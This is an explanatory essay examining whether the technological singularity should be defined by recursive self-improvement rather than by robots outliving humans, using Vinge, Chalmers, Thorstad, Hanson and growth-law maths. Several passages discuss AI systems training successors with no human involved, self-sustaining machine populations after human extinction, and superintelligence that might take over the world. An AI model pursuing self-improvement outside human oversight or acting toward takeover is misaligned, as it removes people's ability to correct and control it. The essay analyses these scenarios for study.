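# Recursive self-improvement as the defining feature of the technological singularity, compared with robots that outlive humans

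## What is a technological singularity, and what does it mean for robots to outlive humans?

The technological singularity is a hypothetical period in which machine intelligence drives technological change so fast that earlier expectations are no longer a guide to what comes next. Writers disagree about its exact definition, including what machines would have to do to bring it about. Two imagined futures illustrate the disagreement. In one, AI systems in a data centre develop their own successors without human involvement, producing four generations within a year, each better at research than the one before. In the other, robots go on repairing one another for a thousand years after the last human dies. They keep the power on, replace worn joints and build new robots from the old drawings, without ever changing the design.

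On this view, only the data centre case is a singularity. A singularity needs machines that design better machines, which in turn design better ones, without human input and in cycles much shorter than today's. The thousand years of repair involve no progress, though they may be the stranger future and are clearly the worse one for humans. Someone who had watched the robots in their tenth year could predict what they would be doing in their nine hundredth.

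### Where the word comes from

Mathematicians and physicists used the word "singularity" before anyone applied it to technology. In one common mathematical use, a singularity is a point at which a quantity rises to infinity. The philosopher Toby Ord keeps to that sense in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (Ord, 2026) and remarks that futurists borrowed the term for various pivotal moments, "often with an almost mystical undertone". In physics, a singularity is a place where gravity is so strong that, according to the essay *Is This the Singularity?*, the usual equations for spacetime no longer make sense.

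The earliest known use of "singularity" for technological change goes back to the mathematician John von Neumann, and the evidence for it is a single sentence. In *John von Neumann*, a memorial article, Ulam (1958) recalled a conversation about the ever faster progress of technology and changes in how people live. These seemed to be leading towards "some essential singularity in the history of the race", after which human affairs could not continue in their familiar form. The sentence does not mention thinking machines. It is also unclear how much of the wording is von Neumann's, because Ulam puts quotation marks around his preceding remark, a worry that people might one day lose interest in abstract science, but not around the remark about the singularity.

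Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and science-fiction writer, brought machines into the idea of the singularity. In January 1983, in the magazine *Omni*, he predicted that people would soon create intelligences greater than their own. *17 Definitions of the Technological Singularity* (Danaylov, 2012) reprints the passage, which compares the resulting transition to the centre of a black hole because nobody could see past it. Vinge wrote that anyone setting a story more than a century ahead needed a nuclear war in between so that the world would stay intelligible.

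Ten years later, Vinge (1993) gave the idea its best-known form in *Vernor Vinge on the Singularity*. He expected the technical means for superhuman intelligence within thirty years and saw four routes to it: computers that "wake up", large networks that do the same, links between people and computers so close that the users count as superhuman, and biological improvement of the human intellect. He expected greater intelligence to speed up progress, including the creation of still more intelligent beings "on a still-shorter time scale". His account includes the repeated improvement and shrinking cycles that the view under examination requires, but it does not exclude humans, since two of the four routes enhance human intelligence. Von Neumann seemed to Vinge to be thinking of normal progress, whereas Vinge considered superhuman intelligence the essence of the singularity.

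By 2026 the heads of AI companies commonly used the word "singularity". In July Sam Altman of OpenAI claimed that the singularity had arrived, according to ABC News' *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman claims AI singularity has arrived* (2026). In October Jack Clark, a co-founder of the AI company Anthropic, told an audience at the IMF and World Bank meetings in Bangkok that "the singularity is here". Judging by Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic Co-Founder Jack Clark Sees AI Driving US GDP Toward $44 Trillion* (2026), he meant a feedback loop in which better AI helps researchers make discoveries, the discoveries improve technology and infrastructure, and these allow more capable AI. Human scientists still work in this loop, each perhaps supervising hundreds of AI systems.

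In May, Clark had described something stricter, a system that trains a more powerful successor with no human involved. He put the chance of that at about 30 per cent by 2027 and 60 per cent by the end of 2028, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic co-founder maps out how recursive AI improvement could outpace the humans* (2026). Unless he had changed his mind by October, the singularity he announced that month is looser than a system that trains its own successor. *Welcome to the singularity* (Kahn, 2026) attributes a similarly loose usage to Silicon Valley's leaders, who mean a turning point when AI drives change faster than humans can keep up. That is fairly close to von Neumann's remark, with AI added, and does not specify who designs the machines.

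### Four terms

Recursive self-improvement is a process in which AI systems help build more capable AI systems, which then do the same work better. Anthropic tested one step of this process on a small scale by having models speed up a program that trains a small language model as much as possible. According to Clark's figures in The Decoder, the average speed-up rose from 2.9 times in May 2025 to 52 times in April 2026, while a human researcher would need four to eight hours to reach four times. One cycle of self-improvement is complete if a model's work of this kind goes into training its successor and the successor is better at the same work. The test alone does not establish that this happened.

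Definitions of recursive self-improvement differ in how much of the work humans do. Ord applies the term to everything from research in which humans still do almost all of the work to research in which AI does all of it, and he includes cases where the gains soon fizzle out. The economist Korinek uses it more narrowly, for AI models advanced enough to train even better successors. Only the far end of Ord's range, where humans contribute nothing, fits the view examined here.

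An intelligence explosion is a rapidly accelerating rise in AI capability produced by recursive self-improvement. The phrase goes back to the statistician I. J. Good, who argued in 1965 that a machine better than people at all intellectual work would also be better at designing machines. Recursive self-improvement can also level off. Suppose a system starts with a score of 100. If each generation gains half as much as the one before, adding 10 points, then 5, then 2.5, the score never reaches 120. If the gains double instead, from 10 to 20, 40 and 80, the score reaches 250 after four generations and is rising faster with each one. Both series are recursive self-improvement, but only the second is an intelligence explosion, which doesn't require capability to become infinite.

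Superintelligence means an intellect far beyond the best human minds in nearly every field. The philosopher Nick Bostrom, whose 1997 definition Danaylov quotes, included scientific creativity, general wisdom and social skills among those fields. On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a researcher at Anthropic, announced that he and the AI system Claude had proved the Riemann hypothesis, a famous problem in mathematics. Two days later Elon Musk declared that superintelligence had undeniably arrived and welcomed his readers to the singularity. The AI researcher Yann LeCun replied that no car could yet drive itself in all conditions and that robots could not match an untrained eight-year-old, according to El Cronista's *Elon Musk, Tesla and SpaceX chief, on AI* (2026). A single proof belongs to one field, so it cannot settle whether superintelligence has arrived by Bostrom's definition. LeCun's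 examples are about physical skill, which robots living without people would more obviously need than a machine designing a better machine.

Speed alone is also a doubtful route to superintelligence. Vinge asked readers to imagine a dog's mind running very fast, and wondered whether a thousand years of dog life would produce any human insight.

Generation time is the time from when one AI system contributes to research until an improved successor can do the same. Ord explains it with a microphone that picks up its own loudspeaker. If the two are 30 metres apart, the volume rises in steps of about a tenth of a second, because sound takes that long to travel between them. In AI research, the corresponding steps can last months or years. The imagined data centre goes through four generations in a year, so its average generation time is three months, however much each generation improves on the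 last.

### Three ways to outlive humans

A robot can outlive humans in the modest sense that it keeps working for longer than a human life. Some simple machines already last that long, such as a church clock, although it needs people to keep winding it. Humanoid robots are far from lasting that long. In *How Long Until AI Doesn’t Need Humans?*, Ajeya Cotra and Timothy B. Lee debate how machines might manage without people. Cotra works at METR, an organisation that measures what AI systems can do, and Lee is a journalist who has written about robotics. Lee contrasts a human body, which can work for 10, 20 or 30 years in a wide range of situations, with a prototype robot that runs for an hour or two on a battery and needs repair after a few days of use.

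Machines might also keep running for a while after humanity is gone. The Roko Report, a newsletter, describes a thought experiment in which everyone vanishes at once. On the first day, the electricity still flows, factories and trading programs carry on, and news summaries go out to devices that nobody reads. These machines have outlived humanity, but they rely on fuel, spare parts and maintenance that people left behind, and they stop when something essential fails and no machine can replace it.

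A machine population that maintains and replaces itself has no such built-in end. In *Self-sufficient AI*, Cotra (2026) proposes as a milestone an AI population that could survive, reproduce and grow indefinitely without humans. The term covers the AI systems and the robots, factories, mines and power plants they need. In the conversation with Lee, she imagines that a plague kills all humans. The AI systems would then have to repair whatever broke, maintain the power plants, and in time mine quartz and turn it into new chips.

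In such a population, no single machine has to last. If there are 1,000 robots and each wears out after five years, the population holds steady by building 200 new robots a year. Over a thousand years, it goes through 200 complete sets of robots. Lee similarly says that if an AI needed only a thousand humanoid bodies, it could use robots that broke down once a week, since it could constantly repair or replace them, though he thinks the real number would be far larger. Durability reduces the number of replacements needed, but a population of short-lived robots can survive if its factories work quickly enough.

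Of the ways robots might outlive humans, a self-replicating population is the one comparable in scale to the singularity. A very durable robot fits into ordinary human history, and machines that merely keep running after humans are gone eventually stop. A population that renews itself could hold the planet permanently, which would be as large a change as any predicted for the singularity. Yet Cotra's milestone requires only self-reproduction, in which a machine makes another of its own kind, and the new machine can be a faithful copy rather than an improvement.

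### Who draws the contrast

Several authors each supply part of the contrast between improving and lasting. Vinge comes closest to drawing it when he imagines how the singularity might fail to happen. Brains might be far more powerful than the computers of his day, or the philosophers who doubted that machines could think might be right. In that case, he wrote, progress in hardware would level off in the early 2000s because nobody could automate the design work needed for further improvement. People would have some very powerful machines and might look back on the period as a golden age, but it would also be "an end of progress". So for Vinge, there is no singularity without automated design, however powerful machines become. However, he was describing stagnation in a world where humans are still alive, not robots that outlive them.

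Among the definitions that Danaylov collected, Michael Anissimov's reserves "singularity" for greater-than-human intelligence that accelerates progress, and explicitly excludes progress that humans drive. John Smart's lists full autonomy in self-development among the possible marks of the singularity. Piero Scaruffi makes a similar distinction between machines and their makers in *Intelligence is not Artificial*: "There is no machine that has created another machine that is superior." He argues that people create the better machine, and that the machine should not get the credit for evolving. His claim needs more care now than when he made it, because Ord lists AI systems that have found better training algorithms and helped write the code for new AI systems. But Ord calls these minor examples of a partly automated process.

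John Payne (2014), by contrast, commenting on a sceptical article about the singularity in *The Singularity*, called self-replicating robot factories a much stronger candidate for a robotic "singularity" than AI. Robots would build factories that build more robots, until a shortage of resources limited them. The number of robots impressed him, and his argument does not involve better designs. Forethought's *The Industrial Explosion* also treats fully autonomous robot factories as a source of growth in the physical economy, and it calls this growth an industrial explosion, which distinguishes it from an intelligence explosion. The roboticist Hans Moravec, whom Danaylov also quotes, did not separate the two outcomes. He forecast that robots would succeed humanity and conduct their affairs ever faster.

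The oldest wording, a sentence in Ulam's memoir, gives Payne's side some support, because human affairs as people know them would not continue on a planet inhabited only by robots. But the sentence is also about the ever accelerating progress of technology, and the robots make no such progress during their thousand years of repair.

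## Why make self-improvement the defining feature?

The case for making self-improvement the defining feature begins with Good's argument that a machine better than people at all intellectual work would also be better at designing machines. The philosopher David Chalmers (2010) argues in *The Singularity: A Philosophical Analysis* that such a machine could design one more intelligent than any that humans can design. Because humans designed the first machine, this means it could design one more intelligent than itself. The same reasoning applies to each successor, so Chalmers expects a series of ever more intelligent machines, provided each does what it is capable of.

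Ordinary technology also contributes to its own improvement. The inventor and futurist Ray Kurzweil, in *The Singularity is Nearer* (2024), argues that computing gets exponentially cheaper because each advance makes the next one easier to design. An engineer designing chips in 2024 had far better tools than one in 1974, but much the same brain. In Good's series, the designer improves along with the tools, whereas a robot that repairs another robot from the old drawings improves neither.

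### What recursion would explain

Recursive self-improvement gives a reason to expect progress to speed up, whereas most inventions have diminishing returns. The economist Robin Hanson, in IEEE Spectrum's *Economics Of The Singularity* (2008), points out that if engineers keep improving one part of a complex system, each improvement adds less to the whole. For example, the power of a personal computer for a given price doubled every couple of years, but people who used it for typing noticed little difference. Intelligence could be an exception, because every other technology comes from it. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI theorist writing on the blog of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (2007), argues that technology which improves minds "closes the loop", because the improved minds can work on improving minds further.

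Good's argument, however, shows only that each machine can be better than the last, not by how much or how soon. Each gain could be half the previous one, so that the machines' ability levels off, and every step of the argument would still hold. Whether the gains would grow instead depends on how hard each further improvement is to find.

Recursion would also explain why humans stop setting the pace of research. As long as people do some of the work, some of it has to wait for human thought, however good the tools are. Kurzweil (2005) estimates in *The Six Epochs*, the opening chapter of *The Singularity Is Near*, that the basic operations of nerve cells are several million times slower than those of electronic circuits. Vinge writes that animals often adapt no faster than natural selection works, whereas humans can try things out in their heads and solve many problems thousands of times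 faster. He thinks machines that ran such trials much faster still would be as great a departure from the human past as humans are from other animals.

In *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity*, the economist William Nordhaus (2017) points out that cutting an aircraft's pilots from two to one doubles the output per pilot, while cutting them from one to zero makes it infinite. Steam and electricity were like the first cut, since they multiplied human work without replacing human intelligence. The example shows why removing the last human matters to an economist, but it doesn't show that anything gets faster, because a pilotless plane may fly at the same speed as a piloted one. Removing people speeds up the work only if they were slowing it down.

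The failure of prediction is harder to attribute to recursion. Yudkowsky illustrates Vinge's position with Deep Blue, the chess computer that beat the world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997. Anyone who knew exactly where it would move would have to play at its level. One superior mind is enough to defeat this kind of prediction, although even a weak player could have predicted that Deep Blue would beat him. With recursion, people also never catch up, because by the time they had learned what to expect from one generation of machines, they would be dealing with the next.

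### Chalmers's three senses of the word

Chalmers distinguishes a loose, a moderate and a strict sense of "singularity". In the loose sense, it is any process in which ever faster technological change has unpredictable consequences. In the strict sense, it is a point at which speed and intelligence go to infinity.

Chalmers reaches infinity by combining Good's intelligence explosion with what he calls a speed explosion. Suppose AI systems as capable as humans design new processors, and need two years of their own working time to double processing speed. The first doubling takes two calendar years. The designers now run twice as fast, so the next takes one year, then six months, then three. The total, 2 + 1 + 0.5 + 0.25 and so on, never exceeds four years. If each generation is also 10 per cent more intelligent than the one before, both speed and intelligence pass every finite level within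 those four years. The two explosions are logically independent, because machines could become faster without becoming cleverer, or become cleverer at a steady rate of one generation per decade.

The moderate sense is an intelligence explosion through Good's recursive mechanism, whether or not it comes with a speed explosion or goes to infinity. Chalmers says this is "perhaps" the core sense and uses "singularity" that way from then on. He doesn't defend the choice at length, but his discussion of physics supplies a reason. Relativity and quantum mechanics, or a finite supply of energy, would stop the process short of infinity, so the strict sense describes something that probably cannot happen. But human brains are unlikely to be anywhere near the physical limits, so the same mechanism could still take machines far beyond human ability in a fairly short time. Ord adds that some growth is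 faster than exponential but never goes to infinity at a definite date, which is a mathematical reason to keep the moderate and strict senses apart.

Chalmers says less against the loose sense. It is weak because it describes the symptoms of a singularity without giving a cause. Yudkowsky criticizes definitions of this kind, such as one that placed the singularity at the moment when technology develops fastest, just before it slows down. Nothing follows from picking out that moment. He thinks a thesis needs an argument to support it, and the moderate sense has Good's argument.

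### Thorstad's specification

In *Against the singularity hypothesis*, the philosopher David Thorstad (2024) specifies a quantity, a pattern of growth and a break in history to make the hypothesis precise enough to argue against.

The quantity that grows is the general intelligence of artificial agents, through recursive self-improvement, and its growth must accelerate. Thorstad calculates that at 2 per cent a year, intelligence would take almost 350 years to grow a thousandfold. Even if it doubled every two years, it would take twenty. Most defenders of the singularity hypothesis therefore assume hyperbolic growth, in which the quantity approaches infinity at a finite time. In a model of Bostrom's that Thorstad cites, intelligence doubles in 7.5 months, has grown a thousandfold by 17.9 months and approaches infinity at 18 months.

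The growth must also last. Thorstad's warning example is world population, which rose from 1.6 billion in 1900 to 4 billion in 1975. A well-known model from 1960 extended the trend to an infinite population by 2026. It is now 2026, and the United Nations projection that Thorstad cites has the population leveling off at around 11 billion by 2100. For a break in history, growth has to continue until artificial agents orders of magnitude more intelligent than people control humanity's fate. These agents might copy everyone into digital form, or make humans extinct or irrelevant.

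This requires much more than the mechanism alone, and Thorstad, who thinks the hypothesis is plainly false, benefits from the stricter requirement. But he didn't invent it, since Chalmers's own argument ends with machines at least as far beyond the most intelligent human as that human is beyond a mouse. Thorstad also says in a footnote that some weaker economic claims, though contentious, deserve serious consideration. His objections to the growth of machine intelligence therefore don't rule out explosive economic growth for other reasons.

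### Definitions that do without recursion

Yudkowsky sorts writers on the singularity into three schools. Kurzweil belongs to the school of accelerating change, and Good and Yudkowsky himself to the school of the intelligence explosion. Vinge belongs to the "event horizon" school, which holds that the future after superhuman intelligence is unpredictable. The three views support one another in their modest forms but conflict in their strong forms. If technology follows curves smooth enough to predict precisely when advances will arrive, then superhuman minds have not made the future unpredictable or pushed progress off the curve.

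Vinge writes that "the superhumanity is the essence of the Singularity", and that without it people would get only "a glut of technical riches, never properly absorbed". But later in the essay he says the essence is an intellectual runaway. He could say both because he expected superhuman minds to create greater ones, so the two would arrive together. A definition has to choose between them, and most of his essay is about the arrival of superhuman minds.

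In 2005, Kurzweil defined the singularity as a future period in which technology changes so rapidly, and with such deep effects, that it transforms human life irreversibly. He estimated that the rate of progress doubles every decade, so the twenty-first century would bring about 20,000 years of progress at the rate of the early 2000s. Growth would stay finite, but its curve would look vertical to an unenhanced human. By 2024 he was describing the singularity as an event, the merging of human brains with AI, which he expects around 2045. His 2005 and 2024 books both describe a feedback loop, but it includes people and improves technology in general.

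Hanson defines a singularity as an overwhelming departure from earlier trends, followed by very rapid change, and he thinks it has happened before. The hunter-gatherer population doubled roughly every 250,000 years. Farming populations doubled about every 900 years, about 250 times as fast. With industry, the world economy came to double about every 15 years, 60 times as fast again. Hanson says that after a third jump of similar size the economy would double in a week to a month, although dividing 15 years by his factors gives three weeks to three months.

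Hanson expects the jump to come from machines that do most mental work as well as people, probably computer copies of human brains. Factories could make such workers much faster than parents and schools can raise human ones, and their cost would fall as fast as the cost of computing. He also expects a bigger computer industry to improve computers faster, so his scenario includes some feedback. But he says the forecast doesn't depend on how fast the machines' intelligence increases.

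Nordhaus defines a singularity as a time when economic growth crosses 20 per cent a year, a rate at which the economy doubles in less than four years. *Definitions of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, 2026) records that the version Nordhaus published in 2021 keeps this threshold. His 2017 simulation passes it without machines that get better at improving machines. In the simulation, computing technology improves by a constant 10 per cent a year, the number of workers stays fixed, and computers can replace labour fairly easily. The economy invests part of its output in more computers, which do a growing share of the work, and after about 70 years growth is too high to fit on the chart. Workers still earn wages, which rise ever faster.

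Yet Nordhaus uses recursion to explain how a singularity would differ from earlier waves of automation. New technology has always created new tasks for people while automating old ones. The central feature of a singularity, he says, is that machines take over the job of automating tasks, and may then do it faster than new tasks appear. His threshold and his explanation don't always apply to the same case, and in his own simulation only one of them does.

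One advantage of a growth definition is that economists can check it against statistics. Nordhaus ran six tests, mostly on American data from before 2017. Two were weakly positive, and extrapolating from those put the threshold a century or more away. The results are old by the standards of AI, but anyone can repeat the tests. General intelligence, by contrast, has no agreed unit, and Chalmers concedes that the simple form of his argument assumes a single measure of it exists.

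### Four cases

The definitions are easiest to compare on cases in which something is missing. Imagine:

- a lone superintelligence that far surpasses every human but never improves itself or builds a successor;
- an economy that grows by 25 per cent a year because robots and software do the routine work, while people of ordinary ability still do the research;
- AI systems that design better AI systems for a few generations, until the gains run out slightly above the level of the best human researchers;
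- immortal robots about as capable as human engineers, whose numbers and design never change.

In the table, "possibly" means the answer depends on how much technology or the economy speeds up, which the case description does not specify.

| Definition | Lone superintelligence | Fast growth, human researchers | Self-improvement that levels off | Immortal robots |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chalmers, loose sense | Possibly | Possibly | Possibly | No |
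| Chalmers, moderate sense | No | No | No | No |
| Chalmers, strict sense | No | No | No | No |
| Thorstad | No | No | No | No |
| Vinge, superhuman intelligence | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| Kurzweil, accelerating change | Possibly | Possibly | Possibly | No |
| Hanson, break in growth | Possibly | No, too slow | Possibly | No |
| Nordhaus, growth above 20 per cent | Possibly | Yes | Possibly | No |

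The lone superintelligence is the hardest case for defining the singularity by recursion. A single such machine might cure most diseases or take over the world, and it would seem odd to tell the people living through this that no singularity had occurred. Chalmers's argument partly answers this objection. It predicts superintelligence only in the absence of "defeaters", meaning anything that keeps intelligent systems from using their ability to create other intelligent systems, and he counts disinclination as one. A superintelligence that could build a better machine but doesn't want to would be an intelligence explosion that stopped early. This explains why the case falls outside his definition, but the world would be just as strange for the people living in it.

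The economists Nordhaus and Hanson would disagree about whether fast growth with human researchers counts as a singularity. At 25 per cent growth a year, the economy doubles in just over three years. That is well above Nordhaus's threshold, but only about five times as fast as the growth Hanson starts from, and he has in mind jumps of 60 times or more. Vinge would consider it the glut of technical riches, not a singularity, unless the researchers had become superhuman through their links with computers.

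If machines design better machines but the gains level off without an intelligence explosion, the self-improvement is recursive but does not produce a singularity in Chalmers's moderate sense. Recursion therefore cannot be the whole test. The test also cannot require gains that never end, because physical limits would eventually stop any explosion. It should depend on how far the process gets before then. Yudkowsky's strong claim, for example, includes the condition that self-improvement produces minds orders of magnitude more powerful than human ones before it reaches physical limits.

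The immortal robots don't count as a singularity under any of the definitions. If humans are extinct, the robots meet part of Thorstad's third condition, a break in human history, but growing intelligence did not cause that break. Vinge doubts that a mind of fixed capacity can live forever in any interesting sense. After a few thousand years, he writes, it would look "more like a repeating tape loop than a person". He was thinking of people made immortal, but the remark applies at least as well to a robot that has spent nine centuries repairing itself without improving.

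One of the answers would change if the robots multiplied but kept their design. If their output grew by 25 per cent a year, they would exceed Nordhaus's threshold until they ran short of materials. Cunningham quotes the economists Trammell and Korinek, who hold that machines able to copy themselves would dramatically raise growth, while automating research might not do so on its own. This is Payne's case for robot factories in economic terms.

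### Words and causes

Every definition in the table excludes the immortal robots, so the self-improvement test isn't needed to rule them out. Anyone who thinks a singularity involves superhuman minds, accelerating technology, or explosive growth can already exclude them. The test does make a difference for the lone superintelligence and for fast growth with human researchers, but the disagreement there is largely about words. Chalmers and Hanson could agree on every event of the next hundred years and still disagree about whether to call any of it a singularity.

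The statement that a singularity needs machines that design better machines can also be a causal claim that nothing else could change the world so much or so fast. That claim would be false if Hanson's copied brains, no cleverer than the originals, made the economy double every month, though Chalmers could still keep his definition. Recursion itself might not produce such rapid change either, since self-improvement can level off.

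The view that a singularity requires self-improvement without human input, in much shorter cycles, goes beyond Chalmers's moderate sense of the term on both counts. His sense allows an intelligence explosion without a speed explosion, so the cycles need not shrink. Good called the ultraintelligent machine the last invention people "need ever make", so human designers would be unnecessary but could still take part. Yudkowsky even allows for a loop in which humans with brain-computer interfaces design the next generation of interfaces. The two extra conditions make more sense as claims about what would cause runaway progress. It would happen only if design cycles became very short, and they could become that short only if no step had to wait for a human to think.

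## When would machines that design machines produce runaway progress?

In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, Good (1966) reasoned that a machine better than people at all intellectual work would also be better at designing machines, so there would "unquestionably" be an intelligence explosion. He favoured building such a machine, and he opened the article by claiming that human survival depends on building it early.

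"Unquestionably" is too strong, because the premise doesn't specify how large each improvement would be or how soon it would come. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, quote his conclusion as an example of assuming that automating research guarantees acceleration. They argue that it doesn't if new ideas become too hard to find or if another part of the process holds everything up.

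### From human-level AI to superintelligence

Chalmers restated the argument as three premises, so that anyone who rejects the conclusion has to say where the argument fails. The first is that there will be AI at least as intelligent as an average human. The second is that if there is, there will soon be AI more intelligent than the most intelligent human, which he calls AI+. The third is that if there is AI+, there will soon be superintelligence. He allows centuries for human-level AI to arrive and decades for each later step.

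He gives two main arguments for human-level AI. The first is that the brain is a machine, and people will eventually be able to simulate it closely enough to reproduce what it does. The second is that evolution produced human intelligence without foresight, so people, who have foresight, should be able to do it much faster.

Whether human-level AI leads to AI+ depends on how people build the first human-level AI. If they write it as a program or train it with a learning algorithm, they can probably improve the program or the algorithm. Chalmers calls such methods extendible. Ordinary human reproduction also creates human-level intelligence, but getting better at it would not make all the children geniuses. Simulating a brain has the same drawback, since a more accurate simulation is only more like the original. Robots that build copies of themselves from old drawings also have this drawback,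 because they can at best make a perfect copy.

Suppose the first AI+ is 10 per cent more intelligent than its designers, and each machine can design another that is 10 per cent more intelligent than itself. If superintelligence means a hundred times human intelligence, the machines reach it in 49 generations. If each machine is instead twice as intelligent as its designer, they reach it in seven.

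Most of this argument is definition or arithmetic, except for the assumption that when machines become more intelligent, their ability to design intelligent machines rises at least in proportion. Chalmers calls this the proportionality thesis and considers it the most crucial assumption. It matters because people could build human-level AI, and even improve on it, without causing an intelligence explosion. This could happen if, for example, each gain were only half the one before.

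The thesis has to hold only for the 49 generations or the seven, and it doesn't have to be about general intelligence. Chalmers suggests programming ability as an alternative. If better programmers can create programs that are better programmers still, programming ability could explode by itself. He leaves open whether the ability to do science or to make peace would rise along with it.

He offers little evidence for the thesis, however. He expects a 10 per cent gain in intelligence to bring breakthroughs that make the next gain larger. He also suggests that a fairly small difference in ability separated Alan Turing, who could design a computer, from an average human, who could design nothing of importance. Thorstad replies that this is a single case from the beginning of computing, when the easy discoveries had yet to be made. The case also concerns design ability rather than intelligence,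 because some of Turing's contemporaries were more intelligent than he was but much worse at designing computers. And it isn't clear that Turing's machines could design anything, so the example ends after one generation. Thorstad's criticisms are right, and they leave the proportionality thesis without historical support, though they don't show that it is false.

Walsh (2016), in *The Singularity May Never Be Near*, objects that being good at a task is different from being good at improving one's ability to do it. By 2016, deep learning, the training of large neural networks, had made computers much better at recognizing speech but no better at devising learning algorithms, which people still did with difficulty. Humans are not much good at improving their own intelligence either. They learn new tasks fairly easily, but their raw scores on intelligence tests have risen only slowly over the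 past century.

The deep learning example is out of date, since Cunningham and colleagues report that AI agents now find ways to speed up the training of language models. But the distinction is still useful, because a machine might pass every exam humans can set and contribute nothing to the design of its successor.

Walsh also sees no reason why human intelligence should be a tipping point, and asks whether a machine would have to surpass the average person or the smartest person who ever lived. Even a superhuman machine might not be good enough at improving itself to start an intelligence explosion. Chalmers allows for the opposite possibility, that a system well below the human level could start one if it happened to be good at improving itself.

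### The growth law

A simple equation makes the disagreement about proportionality more precise:

dA/dt = kA^r

Here A is the level of AI technology, and dA/dt is the speed at which it improves. The constant k sets the initial pace. The exponent r is the percentage by which the speed of progress rises when A rises by 1 per cent. It combines all the effects of an improvement on later research, both helpful and unhelpful. For example, better AI systems get more research done, but the remaining ideas are harder to find.

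Take A = 1 at the start and k = 1 a year, so that progress begins at the same speed whatever r is.

| Time | r = 0.5 | r = 1 | r = 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 year | 2.25 | 2.7 | 4 |
| 1.8 years | 3.6 | 6.0 | 100 |
| 2 years | 4 | 7.4 | infinite |

With r = 0.5, each doubling of A takes longer than the one before: about 10 months, then 14, then 20. With r = 1, every doubling takes a little over eight months, which is exponential growth. With r = 1.5, the doublings take about 7 months, 5 months, 3.5 months and 2.5 months, and infinitely many fit into two years. The solution is then A = 1/(1 − t/2)², where t is the time in years, and the denominator is zero at t = 2.

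Progress runs away if r is above 1 and stays there, but growth doesn't change abruptly as r crosses 1. After two years, A is about 6.2 if r is 0.9 and about 9.3 if r is 1.1, so people living through those years might have trouble telling whether r was above or below 1. With r = 1.1, A becomes infinite only after ten years.

The equation goes to infinity only because r stays at 1.5 however large A becomes, and in reality something would bring r down first. With r = 1.5, a doubling would take about five hours once A had reached a million and 18 seconds once it had reached a trillion, which is too little time to train or test anything. The supply of energy is also finite. The practical issue is how large A would become before r fell. If growth stopped when A reached 100, AI would still have improved a hundredfold in less than two years.

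Cunningham and colleagues focus on self-sustaining acceleration, in which AI progress keeps speeding up while human labour, computing power and other outside inputs stay fixed. They reserve the term "intelligence explosion" for growth that becomes infinite in a finite time, a much stricter definition than Good's.

In the equation, Chalmers's gain of 10 per cent per generation gives r = 1 if every generation takes equally long. For r to exceed 1, the gains have to grow or the generations have to get shorter. The equation also treats progress as continuous, so it leaves out the time each round takes, which Ord illustrated with his microphone example.

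Bostrom's model, in which intelligence approaches infinity after 18 months, requires a higher exponent. As Thorstad explains it, Bostrom calculates how fast AI improves by dividing the design effort by the difficulty of improving it, which he calls recalcitrance. If the effort grows in proportion to the machines' intelligence and the difficulty stays the same, r is 1. But Bostrom also assumes that a machine twice as intelligent is half as hard to improve, which raises r to 2. He bases this on Moore's law, the doubling of the number of transistors on a chip about every two years. He supposes that this, combined with better software, doubled what computers could do every 18 months with roughly constant effort.

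Thorstad rejects both parts of that supposition. Doubling a computer's transistors does not double its intelligence, and the effort needed for each doubling rose enormously. On his reading of the history, AI gets harder to improve as it gets better, in which case Bostrom's formula gives slower than exponential growth.

### Ideas that get harder to find

Thorstad's most important objection is that good ideas become harder to find, and he supports it with several examples, including the history of chip making. He compares research to fishing in a pond that nobody restocks, where the first fish are easy to catch and the remaining ones are harder. In the 1950s, American drug companies won approval for over 40 new drugs per billion dollars of research spending, adjusted for inflation. By the 2000s, the figure was less than one. Between 1971 and 2014, semiconductor research became 18 times less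 productive, and Moore's law continued only because the industry put vastly more people and money into it.

Replacing human researchers with machines wouldn't solve this, he argues, because the easy discoveries have already been made. He concedes that research has slowed partly because people have to master ever more knowledge before they can add to it, and that machines would be much better at that.

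The usual reply to the problem of diminishing returns is that self-improvement also increases research effort. The number of transistors on a chip grew exponentially for four decades, even though ideas were getting harder to find, because research effort grew fast enough to make up for it. In recursive self-improvement, the improved AI systems would supply the extra effort instead of people. Eth and Davidson (2025), in *Will AI R&D automation cause a software intelligence explosion?*, look at how quickly research has improved AI algorithms so far and argue that this feedback could be strong enough to overcome the diminishing returns.

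If so, ideas that are harder to find lower r, but not necessarily below 1. Thorstad points out that even a slight decline in research productivity becomes very large over many cycles of self-improvement. But growth in research effort would compound over the same cycles, and the outcome depends on which compounds faster. His evidence from other industries can't settle this, because the products of those industries, such as new drugs, do little or none of the research.

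Evidence from AI is more relevant, and some of it favours Thorstad. Cunningham and colleagues describe an experiment in which AI agents tried to speed up the training of a small language model. The agents found improvements cheaply at first, but their progress levelled off after a few thousand dollars per run, while spending on human researchers kept producing improvements.

### Bottlenecks, physical limits and units

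The slowest part of a process limits how fast the whole can go. Thorstad gives the example of an algorithm in which engineers can speed up nine tenths of the work as much as they like but can't speed up the remaining tenth, so it will never run more than ten times as fast as before. He expects many such obstacles in hardware, because someone has to mine the materials, build the factories and generate the power. People might speed up some of this work considerably, but they couldn't plausibly make all of it thousands of times more efficient overnight.

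Software has bottlenecks too. Suppose that training an AI system has two necessary parts, each of which takes 50 hours of computing, and that AI systems doing research are good at improving only one of them. They cut it from 50 hours to 5, and then to half an hour. The total falls from 100 hours to 55 and then to 50.5, so the second tenfold improvement saves only 4.5 hours. Cunningham and colleagues call this pattern a growth spurt. Progress accelerates for a while and then stalls, unless the AI systems also learn to improve the other part.

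That last condition is the best answer to Thorstad. Once a bottleneck is holding everything else up, researchers gain most by working on it, and whether it stops progress depends on how good AI systems are at solving it. A bottleneck that imposed a tenfold limit would rule out machines that are orders of magnitude more intelligent than people, which Thorstad takes the singularity hypothesis to require, but it would not rule out a few years of accelerating progress.

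Physical limits are a weaker objection. Thorstad notes that the transistors in the best circuits are only about ten times as wide as an atom, that packing them more tightly produces dangerous amounts of heat, and that new chip factories cost billions of dollars. But software can improve without smaller transistors. Chalmers expects the energy supply to last for many generations of machines, which would probably find new ways to use it.

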